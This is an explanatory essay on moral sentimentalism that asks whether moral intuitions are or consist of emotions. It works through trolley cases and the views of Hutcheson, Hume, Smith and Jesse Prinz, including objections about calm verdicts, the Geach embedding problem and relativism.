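# Moral Intuitions as Emotions: Sentimentalist Accounts and Their Evidence

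## What it means to say that a moral intuition is an emotion

Moral sentimentalism is a family of philosophical views that give emotions and desires a leading part in morality. Its modern form began in eighteenth-century Britain with Francis Hutcheson and then David Hume, and recent psychological work on emotion in moral thinking has revived interest in it. A moral intuition is an immediate impression that something is right or wrong, which a person does not infer from other beliefs. Philosophers use these intuitions as starting points in moral argument. Some sentimentalists hold that a moral intuition is an emotion, or consists partly of one, while their opponents take it to be an intellectual state that emotion may accompany or follow.

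The usual examples involve a runaway trolley. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) adapted a case of Philippa Foot's in which a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen. In the switch case, a bystander can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson thought that the bystander may do so. In the footbridge case, a person on a bridge over the track can stop the trolley only by pushing a very heavy man over the railing into its path, which will kill him and save the five. Thomson reported that everyone she had asked about this case said that pushing him would be impermissible, but she did not say how many people she had asked.

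Larger surveys find less agreement. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put both cases to 70,000 visitors to a website and asked what the man in the picture should do. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to throw the switch and 51% chose to push. In every country more people endorsed the switch than the push. The visitors chose to take part, and the researchers estimated that a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the 51% is a poor guide to people in general. The survey also recorded only choices, so it does not show how many people, if any, chose the push even though it struck them as wrong.

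A reader to whom the push seems wrong cannot just be counting lives, since both cases weigh one death against five. Awad and colleagues point to two other differences between the cases. First, the heavy man's death is the means of saving the five, while the death of the workman on the side track is a side effect. Second, pushing takes personal force. She may be responding to either difference without being able to name it. She may also feel a jolt of horror when she imagines the push. Sentimentalists and their opponents disagree about how that horror relates to the impression that pushing is wrong.

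### The job an intuition does in argument

People use "intuition" for many things, such as a hunch about a horse race or a mother's sense that her child is lying. Antti Kauppinen's *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition* identifies the relevant sense by the role intuitions play in philosophical argument. Someone who has the intuition that pushing is wrong may use that claim as a premise without deriving it from another.

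Thomson's own argument uses an intuition as evidence against a principle. She credits Foot with the solution that killing one is worse than letting five die. It would follow that a bystander may not throw the switch, since he would kill one person to avoid letting five die. Thomson took it that he may throw it, without offering a proof, and rejected the principle. She then looked for an explanation (roughly, that turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anybody's rights, while shoving a man does), but such an explanation has to fit the verdicts, and if it had failed she would have looked for another and kept the verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) has a similar example, also from Thomson, in which a surgeon could save five patients by secretly cutting up a healthy visitor for organs. Act utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if and only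 if it maximizes well-being, appears to permit this. Philosophers count it against the theory that the surgeon's act seems impermissible.

Kauppinen allows for a stronger and a weaker role for intuitions in supporting moral beliefs. In the stronger role, having the intuition gives a person some justification for the matching belief, which later evidence can overturn. In the weaker role, it entitles her to treat the proposition as initially credible while she adjusts her principles and verdicts to each other until they cohere, a process philosophers call the search for reflective equilibrium. Whether intuitions deserve either role is a separate question from what they are.

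### Seeming, believing and being inclined to believe

People sometimes have intuitions whose content they disbelieve. This is a problem for the simplest account of intuitions, which is that they are beliefs. David Lewis held this view and wrote that our intuitions "are simply opinions".

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in small fins, which splay outward on one line and fold back over the other. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines and knows that they are equal. Philosophers call the state in which something strikes a person as true a seeming or an appearance, and the illusion shows that this state can persist when she believes the opposite.

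A convinced utilitarian on the footbridge may believe, for reasons she can give, that she ought to push, while pushing still seems wrong to her. If that intuition were a belief, she would hold two contradictory beliefs and we could fairly accuse her of incoherence. But her position looks much more like that of someone who knows the two lines are equal and still sees them as unequal. Kauppinen takes this argument from Ole Koksvik, and it is a good reason to class intuitions with seemings, but it does not show that the seemings are true. Shelly Kagan has suggested that some moral intuitions may be illusions that persist in the same way.

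A more cautious view is that an intuition is an inclination to believe a proposition, which may fall short of belief. This accommodates the utilitarian, who can be inclined to believe something she does not believe. George Bealer objected that such inclinations can lie dormant. A person driving home in heavy traffic may be disposed to accept an axiom of set theory as soon as she thinks of it, yet she is having no intuition about set theory at the time. For Bealer, an intuition is a conscious episode that explains why the person is inclined to believe. Timothy Williamson replied that when he introspects, he finds a conscious inclination to believe and no additional seeming. Bealer's example does not rule out conscious inclinations, so the dispute now rests largely on conflicting reports of introspection, which are unlikely to settle it. Most sentimentalist work on intuitions assumes that seemings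 exist, and the arguments are easiest to follow on that assumption.

Both sides of the dispute about emotion can accept that moral intuitions are seemings. Michael Huemer, who thinks that moral intuitions are intellectual, defines an intuition as a seeming that results from thinking about a proposition and does not depend on perceiving, remembering, introspecting or inferring from other beliefs. Kauppinen accepts this definition but rejects Huemer's intellectualism. He can do both because the definition leaves open what kind of state the seeming is.

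Psychologists often use "intuition" more broadly than philosophers do, for any quick, automatic judgment, including an experienced nurse's immediate judgment that an infant has sepsis. Their results about moral "intuitions" therefore do not necessarily apply to intuitions in the philosophers' sense.

### Four sentimentalist theses

The claim that moral intuitions are emotions is only one of several that a sentimentalist might make in giving emotion the main role in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) uses a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal to distinguish four theses. J., a handyman in a French seaside town, spends a whole day installing a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows. The job would normally have cost more than 600 euros, but J. asks for nothing. The neighbour eats the lunch his wife has cooked and offers J. none. A few days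 later, the neighbour suggests taking a diving course together. J. sees a chance for the neighbour to return the favour and says he would love to come but cannot afford the fee of about 150 euros, and the neighbour goes alone.

Most people who hear this feel something unfriendly towards the neighbour and also think that he treated J. wrongly. The four theses connect the feeling with the wrongness at different points:

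- The explanatory thesis is that emotions explain moral judgments. We think that the neighbour acted wrongly because of what we feel, or at least because we are creatures who feel such things.
- The judgment thesis is about what the thought that he acted wrongly consists of. In its plainest form, the thought is itself an emotional response, wholly or in part. In another form it is a belief about emotional responses, for instance about which ones his behaviour tends to arouse.
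- According to the metaphysical thesis, emotions fix the moral facts. If the neighbour really did act wrongly, that is because his conduct causes, or merits, a response such as anger.
- The epistemic thesis is that emotions justify moral beliefs. Our anger at the neighbour gives us a reason, or part of a reason, to believe that he acted wrongly.

Thoroughgoing sentimentalists accept some version of all four theses, as Kauppinen notes in *Sentimentalism* (2012), but they don't have to. Sabine Roeser holds that moral emotions are a way of grasping moral facts directly, which is a version of the epistemic thesis. But she thinks these facts are non-natural, meaning outside the reach of the natural sciences, and that our emotions do not make them what they are, so she rejects the metaphysical thesis. The combination is not odd in itself, since people can detect a gas leak by smell even though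 their sense of smell does not cause the leak. Roeser does need to explain why our emotions would be good at tracking non-natural facts, a difficulty that someone who accepts the metaphysical thesis may hope to avoid.

The claim that a moral intuition is an emotion belongs with the judgment thesis, since both concern what a moral thought consists of. It is narrower in one respect, because an intuition need not be a judgment. The utilitarian on the footbridge, for example, has the intuition but judges the other way. Jesse Prinz holds that moral judgments consist of emotions. Kauppinen says this only of intuitions and takes moral judgments to be ordinary beliefs. Both accept a version of what can be called "the constitution claim", that a moral intuition or judgment consists, wholly or partly, of an emotion.

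### Cause, accompaniment and constitution

Suppose nearly everyone who finds the push wrong also feels horror at it. Sentimentalists would welcome this finding, but it is consistent with at least three relations between the horror and the intuition.

One possibility is that the emotion causes the intuition. The reader imagines the push, feels horror, and the horror makes the push seem wrong to her. A cause need not be part of its effect. A loud bang can make someone believe that a car has backfired, but the bang is not part of the belief. Someone who thinks that horror causes the intuition can therefore accept the explanatory thesis and still hold that the intuition itself is as intellectual as an intuition about logic.

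Another possibility is accompaniment, in which the horror occurs with the intuition but does not help produce it. Perhaps the reader registers that pushing uses the man as a tool, and this separately makes the push seem wrong and horrifies her. Or perhaps the push seems wrong to her first, and she is horrified because it seems wrong. The intuition then causes the emotion, and the explanatory thesis is false of her case.

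The last is constitution. Here the reader does not have a feeling and, next to it, an impression of wrongness. Her horror, directed at the push, is the push's seeming wrong to her, or is part of what that seeming consists of. Philosophers compare a statue with its clay. The clay does not cause the statue in the way that the sculptor does, and it does not merely turn up wherever the statue is. The statue consists of it. (Most philosophers add that the statue and the clay are not strictly identical, since squashing the lump destroys the one and spares the other. A sentimentalist can say the same about intuitions and emotions, which is why "constitutes" is a safer word than "is".)

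These relations have different consequences when the emotion changes or disappears. Imagine that a drug or an injury removes the reader's horror and leaves her reasoning intact. If horror merely accompanied the intuition, the push should still seem just as wrong to her. If horror caused it, the intuition should weaken or vanish unless something else can also produce it, which is possible. If the intuition consisted wholly of horror, the intuition would disappear too. Even then, she might believe that pushing is wrong because she remembers having thought so or accepts a rule against killing. This makes the constitution claim hard to test, because she could give the same verdict with or without the intuition, and an experimenter could not tell the difference from her answer alone.

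Imaging studies have found activity in brain areas associated with emotion while people make moral judgments, but Kauppinen points out that such data leave open whether the emotions cause the judgments, the judgments cause the emotions, or the emotions constitute the judgments. Experiments in which a change of emotion changes people's verdicts are somewhat more informative, since they count against the view that the emotion merely accompanies the verdict, at least for the emotion and verdicts in question. However, they do not show whether the emotion causes the verdict or constitutes it. They are also compatible with the views of sentimentalism's traditional opponents, who have always said that emotion influences moral judgment and have usually thought it a bad influence.

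### What an emotion is about

An intuition has content, such as that pushing the man is wrong. An emotion can constitute that intuition only if it has content too, and a bare sensation such as a racing heart does not seem to have any.

Philosophers of emotion commonly distinguish an emotion's target from its formal object. When a hiker meets a bear and is afraid, the target of her fear is the bear, the thing her fear is directed at. The formal object is the property her fear presents the bear as having, which is being dangerous. Targets vary from one fear to the next (a bear, an exam, a lump under the skin), but the formal object stays the same. The formal object also explains when fear is out of place. If the bear turns out to be stuffed, the hiker's fear has presented it as dangerous when it is not.

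Fear can also behave like a seeming. Some people fear flying even though they believe the plane is safe, and philosophers call an emotion "recalcitrant" when it persists despite a contrary belief. Such fear resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, except that we find something slightly amiss in a person who fears what she believes to be safe, but not in a person to whom the lines still look unequal. Kauppinen grants this difference and conjectures that we expect emotions to respond to reason more than eyesight does.

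All this helps the constitution claim, since it shows how an emotion could present the world as being a certain way. A defender of intellectual intuitions can accept this and still reject the constitution claim, by arguing that the hiker's fear has two separable parts, an appearance of danger and a feeling, and that only the appearance presents the situation as dangerous. In the footbridge case, the intuition would then be part of the horror but would not consist of feeling, even partly. Kauppinen calls this an "add-on" view, because it treats the feeling as an extra. A sentimentalist has to reply that the feeling itself presents the push as wrong.

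A sentimentalist must also find an emotion with the right formal object, the property that the emotion presents its target as having. Fear for the heavy man would present his situation as dangerous, but danger is not a moral property, so the fear would not present the push as wrong. Anger seems more suitable, but people get angry at a computer that freezes without thinking that the computer has wronged them.

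## Hutcheson, Hume and Smith on approval as a feeling

The eighteenth-century sentimentalists asked which part of human nature makes us approve of some people and blame others. Hutcheson answered that we have a sense for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, he defined a sense as any tendency of the mind to receive ideas without our willing it, and to feel pleasure and pain. Sight and taste fit this definition, and so does a good ear for music, since two listeners may hear the same notes equally well while only one enjoys the harmony. Hutcheson called capacities like the good ear "internal" senses because they respond to ideas the mind already has. The moral sense is an internal sense through which we take pleasure in contemplating a kind action and love the person who did it, whether or not we expect to gain anything.

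Hutcheson reached this view by ruling out other explanations of approval. Thomas Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville had traced morality to self-interest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Rationalist Arguments* lists Hutcheson's counterexamples. We do not morally approve of inanimate things that give us pleasure. If two people do us the same good turn, one out of kindness and the other for profit, we do not approve of them equally. We withhold approval from a traitor whose treachery helps us, and we give it to generous people who lived long ago and can do nothing for us. A defender of the self-interest theory might say that we imagine ourselves receiving their help. Hutcheson replied that we should then feel the same love for any man who finds a treasure, since we can just as easily imagine finding one.

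Hutcheson also opposed rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who thought that some actions fit their circumstances and others do not, and that we know this by reason, as we know mathematical truths. In *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728), Hutcheson asked what conformity to reason or truth could mean here. He pointed out that it is true both that protecting property encourages industry and that robbery discourages it, so conformity to truth cannot explain why we approve of protecting property and condemn robbery.

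The rationalist presumably has some particular truth in mind, for instance that an action serves the public good. Hutcheson dealt with this by distinguishing two things we might want when we ask for the reason for an action. An exciting reason is a truth that moves someone to act. A lover of luxury pursues wealth because wealth buys pleasures. A justifying reason is a truth that wins our approval, as when we approve of a man who risks his life in a just war because he is protecting his countrymen. (Hutcheson's "justifying" can mislead a modern reader. He is asking what in fact makes us approve, which leaves open whether we ought to.)

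Exciting reasons come to an end, because the lover of luxury can offer no further truth that makes him want pleasure, and a benevolent person can offer none that makes him want others to be happy. Hutcheson remarks that the truth that a hundred "Felicities" exceed one will not move anybody who lacks kind affections, any more than a man with no desire for heaps will pile up stones just because a hundred exceed one. Justifying reasons also come to an end. Hutcheson could find no truth that makes us approve of pursuing the public good, just as he could find none that makes us like a pleasant fruit.

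This last step is the weak one, because a rationalist can agree that our approval of ultimate ends does not rest on any further truth and say that their goodness is self-evident. Hutcheson has shown that some approval is not inferred, which everybody who believes in moral intuitions accepts, but he has not shown that this approval is a feeling.

The rationalist John Balguy worried instead that virtue becomes arbitrary if it depends on instincts that God could have made otherwise. Hutcheson answered that a benevolent God would not have made us approve of cruelty. Balguy's worry also assumes that our feelings make actions good, and Hutcheson does not seem to have been consistent about whether they do. In the *Essay*, he wrote that things are called good because they cause pleasant perceptions. But in his posthumous *System of Moral Philosophy*, he wrote that we are pleased because the object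 is excellent, which implies that the moral sense only detects goodness.

### Hume's argument from motivation

Hume took over much of this and tried to make the case against reason conclusive. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), gives an argument that comes to this:

1. Moral judgments influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone has no such influence.
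3. So moral judgments do not come from reason alone.

Hume supports the first premise by appealing to the common experience that people hold back from some actions because they think them unjust. The premise does not require that they always do. He defends the second premise at more length. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he divides reasoning into two kinds, one about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and the other about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to know what will settle it, and without some such want the sum would not move him to act. Learning that one thing causes another does not move us either, unless we care about one of them. Hume adds that a passion does not represent anything. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. So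 a passion cannot be true or false, and reason, which is concerned with truth and falsehood, cannot contradict it.

Richard Price, a Welsh minister, rejected the second premise in his *Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758). He thought that someone who sees that she ought to do something already has a motive to do it and needs no separate desire. If so, moral judgments move us because of what we have discovered by reason.

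Hume's answer was that anyone who thinks moral truths bind every rational mind must show that grasping those truths moves every such mind, and that we can learn what causes what only from experience. This puts Price in some difficulty, since some people seem to admit a duty and feel no pull towards it. But these people are also a problem for Hume if his first premise means that moral judgments always motivate. If it means only that they usually do, a rationalist can say that we judge by reason and that a common but separate desire to do right supplies the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a further gap, which is that even if reasoning does not itself move us, it might produce a judgment that does. Hume was too confident in thinking nobody would deny that his conclusion followed.

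### Hume's argument from elimination

Hume's other argument concerns what reason can find:

1. Reason discovers only relations between ideas and matters of fact.
2. The vice of an action is not a relation that reason discovers.
3. It is not a matter of fact that reason infers either.
4. So reason alone does not discover vice.

In support of the second premise, Hume describes an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that outgrows the oak and kills it. The sapling has the same relation to the oak as a murderous son has to his parent, since each destroyed what produced it, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume makes the same point about incest, which we condemn in people but not in animals. If someone objects that animals lack the reasoning ability to see that incest is wrong, Hume replies that the wrongness must exist before anyone can see it, so on the theory he opposes, the animals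 would be doing wrong without knowing it.

To support his third premise, Hume asks the reader to look for the vice in a wilful murder. He says she will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no vice until she looks into her "own breast" and notices a feeling of disapproval towards the murder. He compares vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his day took to be perceptions in the mind.

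Hume's example of an oak sapling that kills its parent tree is not a very good one, because the sapling, unlike a son who kills his parents, doesn't know who its parents are or what they have done for it. Hume replies that the son's will only causes the killing and leaves the relations unchanged. However, owing someone gratitude also looks like a relation, and trees don't owe gratitude. Hume says that only four relations allow demonstration (resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity or number) and challenges his opponents to name another.

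Price rejects Hume's first premise. He argued that the understanding does more than compare ideas and infer facts. It also grasps some simple ideas immediately, including right and wrong. A simple idea has no parts and so cannot be defined, which is why the rationalist cannot meet Hume's challenge by giving a definition. This is a strong reply because Hume argues by elimination, and his list of options omits the one Price defends. However, Price says little about how the understanding grasps these ideas, and we would also expect the impression to be immediate and indefinable if it were a feeling. Hume's argument therefore shows only that if reason does nothing but compare and infer, something else gives us our first impression of right and wrong.

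### How sympathy produces approval

Hume wanted a general mechanism, since he did not think that nature had implanted a separate instinct for each of our many duties. He found that mechanism in sympathy, his word for the passing of any feeling from one person to another, which we would now call empathy.

J., a handyman, spent a day fitting his neighbour's skylight and asked for nothing. A reader who has never met him thinks of his readiness to help and how it usually pleases the people around him. At first she has only an idea of their pleasure. According to Hume, in *Of the love of fame*, the idea of a feeling differs from the feeling itself only in force and liveliness. Our constant, vivid awareness of ourselves passes some of its liveliness to our ideas of people connected to us, whether by human resemblance, nearness, kinship or acquaintance. When the reader's idea of their pleasure becomes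 lively enough, it turns into pleasure of her own. This pleasure makes her feel a kind of love for J. as its source, and that love is her approval of his character. Blame works the same way, with uneasiness in place of pleasure.

Only some pleasures of this sort count as approval. Hume thinks that moral pleasure is a distinct kind, just as the pleasure of good music differs from that of good wine, which nobody calls harmonious. It arises only when we consider a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest". We can esteem an enemy's good qualities in this way even though they harm us.

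Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, also insists that we approve of characters, and of actions only as signs of character. In the footbridge case, then, a Humean spectator who recoils from the push is responding to the sort of person who would do it. Many people would say that the push itself seems wrong, whoever does it, and Hume's account needs some adjustment to cover that impression.

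### When judgment and feeling come apart

Hume saw that sympathy and approval do not vary together. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and with compatriots than with foreigners, yet we "give the same approbation to the same moral qualities in China as in England". An employer may feel more affection for a faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus in a history book, but he still does not call the servant the better man.

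Hume's explanation is that we correct for our position, as we do with our eyes. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful. If each of us judged characters only from where we happened to stand, we would contradict each other constantly, and would contradict ourselves whenever a stranger became a friend. So we settle on what Hume calls a "common point of view", a standpoint that others can share. From it, a judge sets aside her own interests and ties and considers how a character affects the person who has it and the people who deal with him. (Kauppinen later uses this standpoint to say when an emotional intuition deserves trust.)

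The other difficulty is that we admire people of good character even when they do no good. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", Hume writes, and we still love a generous man whom misfortune has put in a dungeon. If approval comes from sympathy with the people he benefits, it is puzzling that we approve when he benefits nobody. Hume explains this by appealing to the imagination. A well-designed house pleases us even if we know that no one will ever live in it. Similarly, when a character is fitted to help others, we imagine its usual effects and feel some pleasure at them without believing that they will occur. The pleasure is stronger when the good happens, but we correct for that difference too.

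These answers raise a question for anyone who thinks that a moral judgment consists of a feeling. Hume admits that judgments are easier to correct than emotions. He says experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language, "where the sentiments are more stubborn". When we blame a crime in ancient history as much as one in our own neighbourhood, he takes us to mean that the ancient crime would arouse the same disapproval if it were equally close. The person who says this may feel very little. If she feels nothing, her judgment is an unfelt verdict, given without any emotional response to the case at the time.

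Hume can reduce the problem by pointing out that some passions, such as kindness to children or a general desire for what is good, are usually so calm that we mistake them for reason and know them mainly by their effects. He also counts the sense of beauty and deformity in actions among the calm impressions. Calm passions can still be strong. In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, Hume observes that a passion which has become a settled principle can govern someone's conduct without noticeable agitation. So a person's lack of agitation when she calls something wrong does not prove that no sentiment is at work. But this makes the theory harder to test, since calm disapproval and intellectual judgment might seem alike to the person who has them.

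But the calm passions do not entirely remove the difficulty. In Hume's example, we may still feel more warmly towards our servant than towards Brutus after we have come to judge Brutus the better man, and our feeling for Brutus is still the weaker one even if we call it calm.

### Is the feeling the judgment, its cause or its evidence?

Hume's words support more than one view of how feeling relates to moral judgment. The best evidence that he thinks feelings constitute moral judgments is his remark that "the very feeling constitutes our praise or admiration". He adds that we do not infer that a character is virtuous from the fact that it pleases us. In feeling this particular pleasure "we in effect feel that it is virtuous". Readers who take Hume to be a non-cognitivist, someone who denies that moral judgments can be true or false, can combine these remarks with his claim that passions represent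 nothing. Prinz's recent revival of Hume also holds that emotions constitute moral judgments.

Only a few pages earlier, however, Hume says that when you call an action vicious you mean only that you have a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. That makes the judgment a report of the speaker's own feeling, and such a report can be true or false. Thomas Reid objected in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) that "he acted well" is about the man, while "his conduct gave me an agreeable feeling" is about the speaker. A listener can deny the first without accusing the speaker of lying about her feelings. Reid is right about that sentence of Hume's, but his objection does not refute the view that approval is a feeling and reports nothing.

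Rachel Cohon's reading avoids much of this trouble. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, she takes moral judgments to be beliefs about which character traits cause pleasure or pain in human spectators. A judge's own feeling can both cause her belief and be evidence for it, as one taster's enjoyment is evidence that a wine generally pleases people. Cohon's reading fits Hume's corrected verdicts, because someone can believe that Brutus would please a closer observer more than her servant does, even while the servant pleases her more now. But it fits much less well with Hume's denial that we infer virtue from pleasure.

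No single answer fits everything Hume wrote. The most workable compromise separates the first felt approval, which consists of the pleasure, from the settled verdict, which is a belief about what people would feel from the common point of view. The drawback is that the constitution claim then holds for the first response but fails for many considered judgments.

### Smith's spectator

Adam Smith, who had been Hutcheson's student at Glasgow, agreed with Hume that approval depends on sympathy but explained sympathy differently. In Hume's account, a feeling passes from one person to another. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the spectator imagines himself in the other person's situation, "bringing the case home to himself", and feels what he supposes he would feel there, which can differ from what the other person feels. One of Smith's examples is a man who has lost his reason and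 laughs and sings, unaware of his condition. We cannot have caught our sorrow for him from him, because he feels none.

Smith bases approval on this comparison. When what we feel on imagining ourselves in another person's place roughly matches what he feels, we notice the match with pleasure and approve of his feeling as proper. If J. raged for a year about the diving course, we would imagine ourselves in his place, feel a milder annoyance, and think his rage excessive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Smith also applied this test to beliefs, humour and business decisions, so it does not distinguish moral approval from other kinds. His account of merit comes closer to doing so. To judge whether someone deserves praise or blame, we ask whether we share the gratitude or resentment of the people he has affected, and whether we can go along with his motives. We blame the neighbour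 because we share J.'s resentment and cannot go along with the neighbour's reasons for giving nothing back.

Our sympathies are partial here too, so Smith asks what an impartial spectator would feel, an informed bystander with no stake in the matter. He uses the same imagined spectator to explain conscience. We want others to sympathise with us, so we try to bring our own passions to a level that such a spectator could share. Smith also allows that we can approve of a feeling we hardly share. If a stranger passes us in the street in great distress and we learn that his father has just died, we may feel almost nothing, but we approve of his grief because we know that we would share it if we took the time to imagine his situation.

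Smith disagrees with Hutcheson most sharply over whether disapproval is one distinctive feeling. Anger varies from case to case, but we recognise it as anger each time. Smith could find no such common character in disapproval, and thought that our horror at cruelty is nothing like our contempt for mean-spiritedness. This helps the sentimentalist in one way, since resenting someone seems to involve seeing them as having wronged somebody, which a general uneasiness does not. But people also feel horror at accidents and contempt for bad poetry, so a sentimentalist who follows Smith has to explain what makes only some instances of these feelings moral disapproval.

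## Prinz's view that moral judgments are made of emotions

Prinz's answer to the problem Smith left open is that an emotion counts as moral disapproval when it comes from a lasting sentiment of the right kind. In his view, a moral judgment results when such an emotion attaches to an action. His 2006 article *The Emotional Basis of Moral Judgments* argues for this, using psychological experiments to support sentimentalism. His *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) gives the full theory and concludes that there is no single true morality.

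The theory depends on the difference between emotions and sentiments. An emotion is a passing state, such as a burst of anger. A sentiment is a lasting disposition to feel various emotions towards something. A father who loves his daughter is disposed to feel joy when she does well and grief if she dies, and he still loves her when he feels neither.

### From a stored rule to a felt verdict

Prinz calls a moral sentiment a rule, and he calls the emotion it produces on a particular occasion a judgment. Prinz illustrates the steps from one to the other with an onlooker who sees a pickpocket at work:

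1. The onlooker classifies what she sees as stealing.
2. The idea of stealing activates her rule against it, which is a sentiment in her long-term memory. She does not feel anything yet.
3. The circumstances determine which emotion the sentiment produces. Somebody else is the thief and stealing is an offence against a person, so she becomes angry.
4. Her anger attaches to her representation of the theft. This combined state, anger at the theft, is her judgment that the theft is wrong.

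She may have to do a lot of reasoning before she gets angry. If the theft were a series of false entries in a company's accounts, she might need a week to recognise it as stealing.

Now suppose she takes a stranger's wallet herself. She again classifies the act as stealing, which activates the same rule. But because she is the offender, the sentiment produces guilt, and her guilt about taking the wallet is her judgment that she did wrong. Prinz thinks guilt moves people to make amends by confessing or doing something good. He cites a study in which Harris and colleagues collected for charity near the confessional of a Catholic church. People on their way to confess were twice as likely to give as people who had just confessed. We would expect this if confessing relieves guilt, although the donations are only indirect evidence of what people felt.

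Other offences call up other emotions. Prinz thinks we feel contempt for offences against the community, such as political corruption, and disgust at offences against what people regard as the natural order, such as bestiality. When we commit an offence of this last kind ourselves, we feel shame. Because disgust makes us want to keep away, he predicts that people may prefer to live near a thief rather than near a man who has sex with animals, even if the thief is the greater threat.

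This gives Prinz his answer to Smith's problem. Someone with a moral sentiment against an action is disposed to feel anger, contempt or disgust when others do it, and guilt or shame when she does it herself. A person who finds liver revolting has only the first disposition, because if she ate some by mistake she would feel sick, not ashamed. I doubt that having both dispositions is enough to make a sentiment moral, though, because a snob about clothes may despise badly dressed people and feel ashamed when he is badly dressed himself, without thinking that bad dress is immoral.

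### Calm verdicts

Prinz, like Hume, has to account for moral judgments that people make without feeling emotion. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected to theories like Prinz's on the grounds that a depressed person may be unmoved by the thought of murder, and it would be uncharitable to say she no longer thinks murder wrong. Prinz agrees that she still thinks it wrong, because she still has the rule against murder. He compares her to someone who truthfully says he dislikes liver without feeling queasy as he says it.

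Elijah Millgram raised a related objection about repetition. A joke makes us laugh less the tenth time, and we say it has become less funny. Seeing homeless people every day also dulls our outrage, but we do not say that homelessness has become less wrong. Prinz replies that repeated exposure sometimes changes people's sentiments, and their moral views with them. In other cases, the sentiment survives and we have just stopped thinking about what we see. He thinks the outrage would return if we reflected on how a rich society can leave people on the street.

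This explains how a calm person can have moral views, but not what she is doing when she calmly thinks "stealing is wrong". According to Prinz, she is running through a sentence stored in memory. He calls this a "verbalized" moral judgment, but adds that strictly speaking it is only a string of words, which has meaning because people use the same words to express emotions on other occasions.

That is plausible for stock remarks, but much less so for new conclusions. Suppose an auditor spends an afternoon working out that a network of shell companies is defrauding pensioners. By the end, she is convinced that the scheme is wrong but is too bored to be angry about it. She cannot have retrieved this verdict from memory, since she had never come across the scheme before. Prinz can say that she is disposed to be angry at fraud and has put that disposition into words. But then her verdict does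 not contain an emotion, and most of us would still call it a moral judgment.

### Moral words in "if" clauses

A similar difficulty arises when people use moral words without making a moral judgment. Peter Geach pointed out that we can argue like this:

1. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Somebody can assert only the first line without disapproving of lying. So if "wrong" only expresses disapproval, it does not have its usual meaning in the "if" clause. The word would then mean one thing in the first line and another in the second, which would make the argument invalid. But the argument is clearly valid.

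According to a review of *The Emotional Construction of Morals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Prinz replies that moral words do more than express feelings. When we say that lying is wrong, we express our disapproval and also assert that lying has the property of being an object of disapproval. The word "wrong" refers to this property in both lines, so the argument is valid. Prinz adds that we can understand "if killing is good, then Stalin was a saint" without approving of killing, just as we can understand "if killing is funny, then Stalin was a comedian" without being amused. We understand "funny" in that sentence because we use it elsewhere to express amusement.

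I think this answers Geach's objection, but it makes the problem of calm verdicts worse. Prinz now grants that someone can consider whether lying is wrong, and draw inferences from the claim that it is, without feeling anything. It is hard to see why she could not also come to believe that lying is wrong without feeling anything, for example because someone she trusts told her. Similarly, a person can understand "if the soup is salty, add water" without tasting the soup, and can also believe that the soup is salty without tasting it.

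### From feelings to moral facts, and to relativism

So far, this theory describes what goes on in people's minds, but Prinz also wants to say what makes moral judgments true. He compares wrongness to colour and funniness, which many philosophers regard as response-dependent properties, meaning properties that we have to explain in terms of the responses they cause or merit. He defines an action as morally wrong just in case there is an observer who has a sentiment of disapproval towards it. He means that the action is wrong relative to that observer and others who share the sentiment, not that one person's disapproval makes it wrong for everyone.

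To connect this definition with the psychology, Prinz uses Fred Dretske's idea that a mental state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. The onlooker's sentiment against stealing responds to things that arouse her disapproval, so it represents them as having that property. Her anger instead represents an offence against a person. This relies on Prinz's view that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes and carry information about our concerns. In his example of a phobia, a lasting fear of spiders represents them as scary, while an episode of fear on meeting a spider represents it as dangerous.

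This conclusion about moral facts does not follow from the psychology, since our emotions might detect something that does not depend on us, as Roeser thinks they do. Prinz rejects this possibility because people condemn such varied things, including some with no victim, that these things seem to have nothing in common except that people condemn them. A critic could reply that some of the condemnation is mistaken, and that we should not expect the mistakes to have anything in common with the cases people get right.

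Prinz's relativism depends on a further step, which is to leave the word "normal" out of his definition of wrongness. Definitions of colour usually mention a normal observer, so a tomato is still red even if a colour-blind person doesn't see it that way. Prinz drops the word because he thinks that people who make moral judgments always count themselves as normal, which makes it redundant. If a gang of pickpockets has no sentiment against robbing tourists but an onlooker does, she speaks truly when she says that the theft was wrong, and a pickpocket also speaks truly when he says that it wasn't. Prinz admits that his definition would allow a single morality if everybody had the same sentiments, but he thinks that they don't.

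On this view, "wrong" works a little like "I". If one person says "I am tired" and another says "I am not tired", they have not contradicted each other. The onlooker and the pickpocket do seem to contradict each other, though, and the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the worry that relativism becomes trivial if they do not. Prinz replies that they can still argue about the facts and about which morality serves them better, since he thinks some moralities are better than others by non-moral standards such as consistency, social stability and well-being. But they would then be discussing which moral rules to have, when they thought they were discussing whether the theft was wrong.

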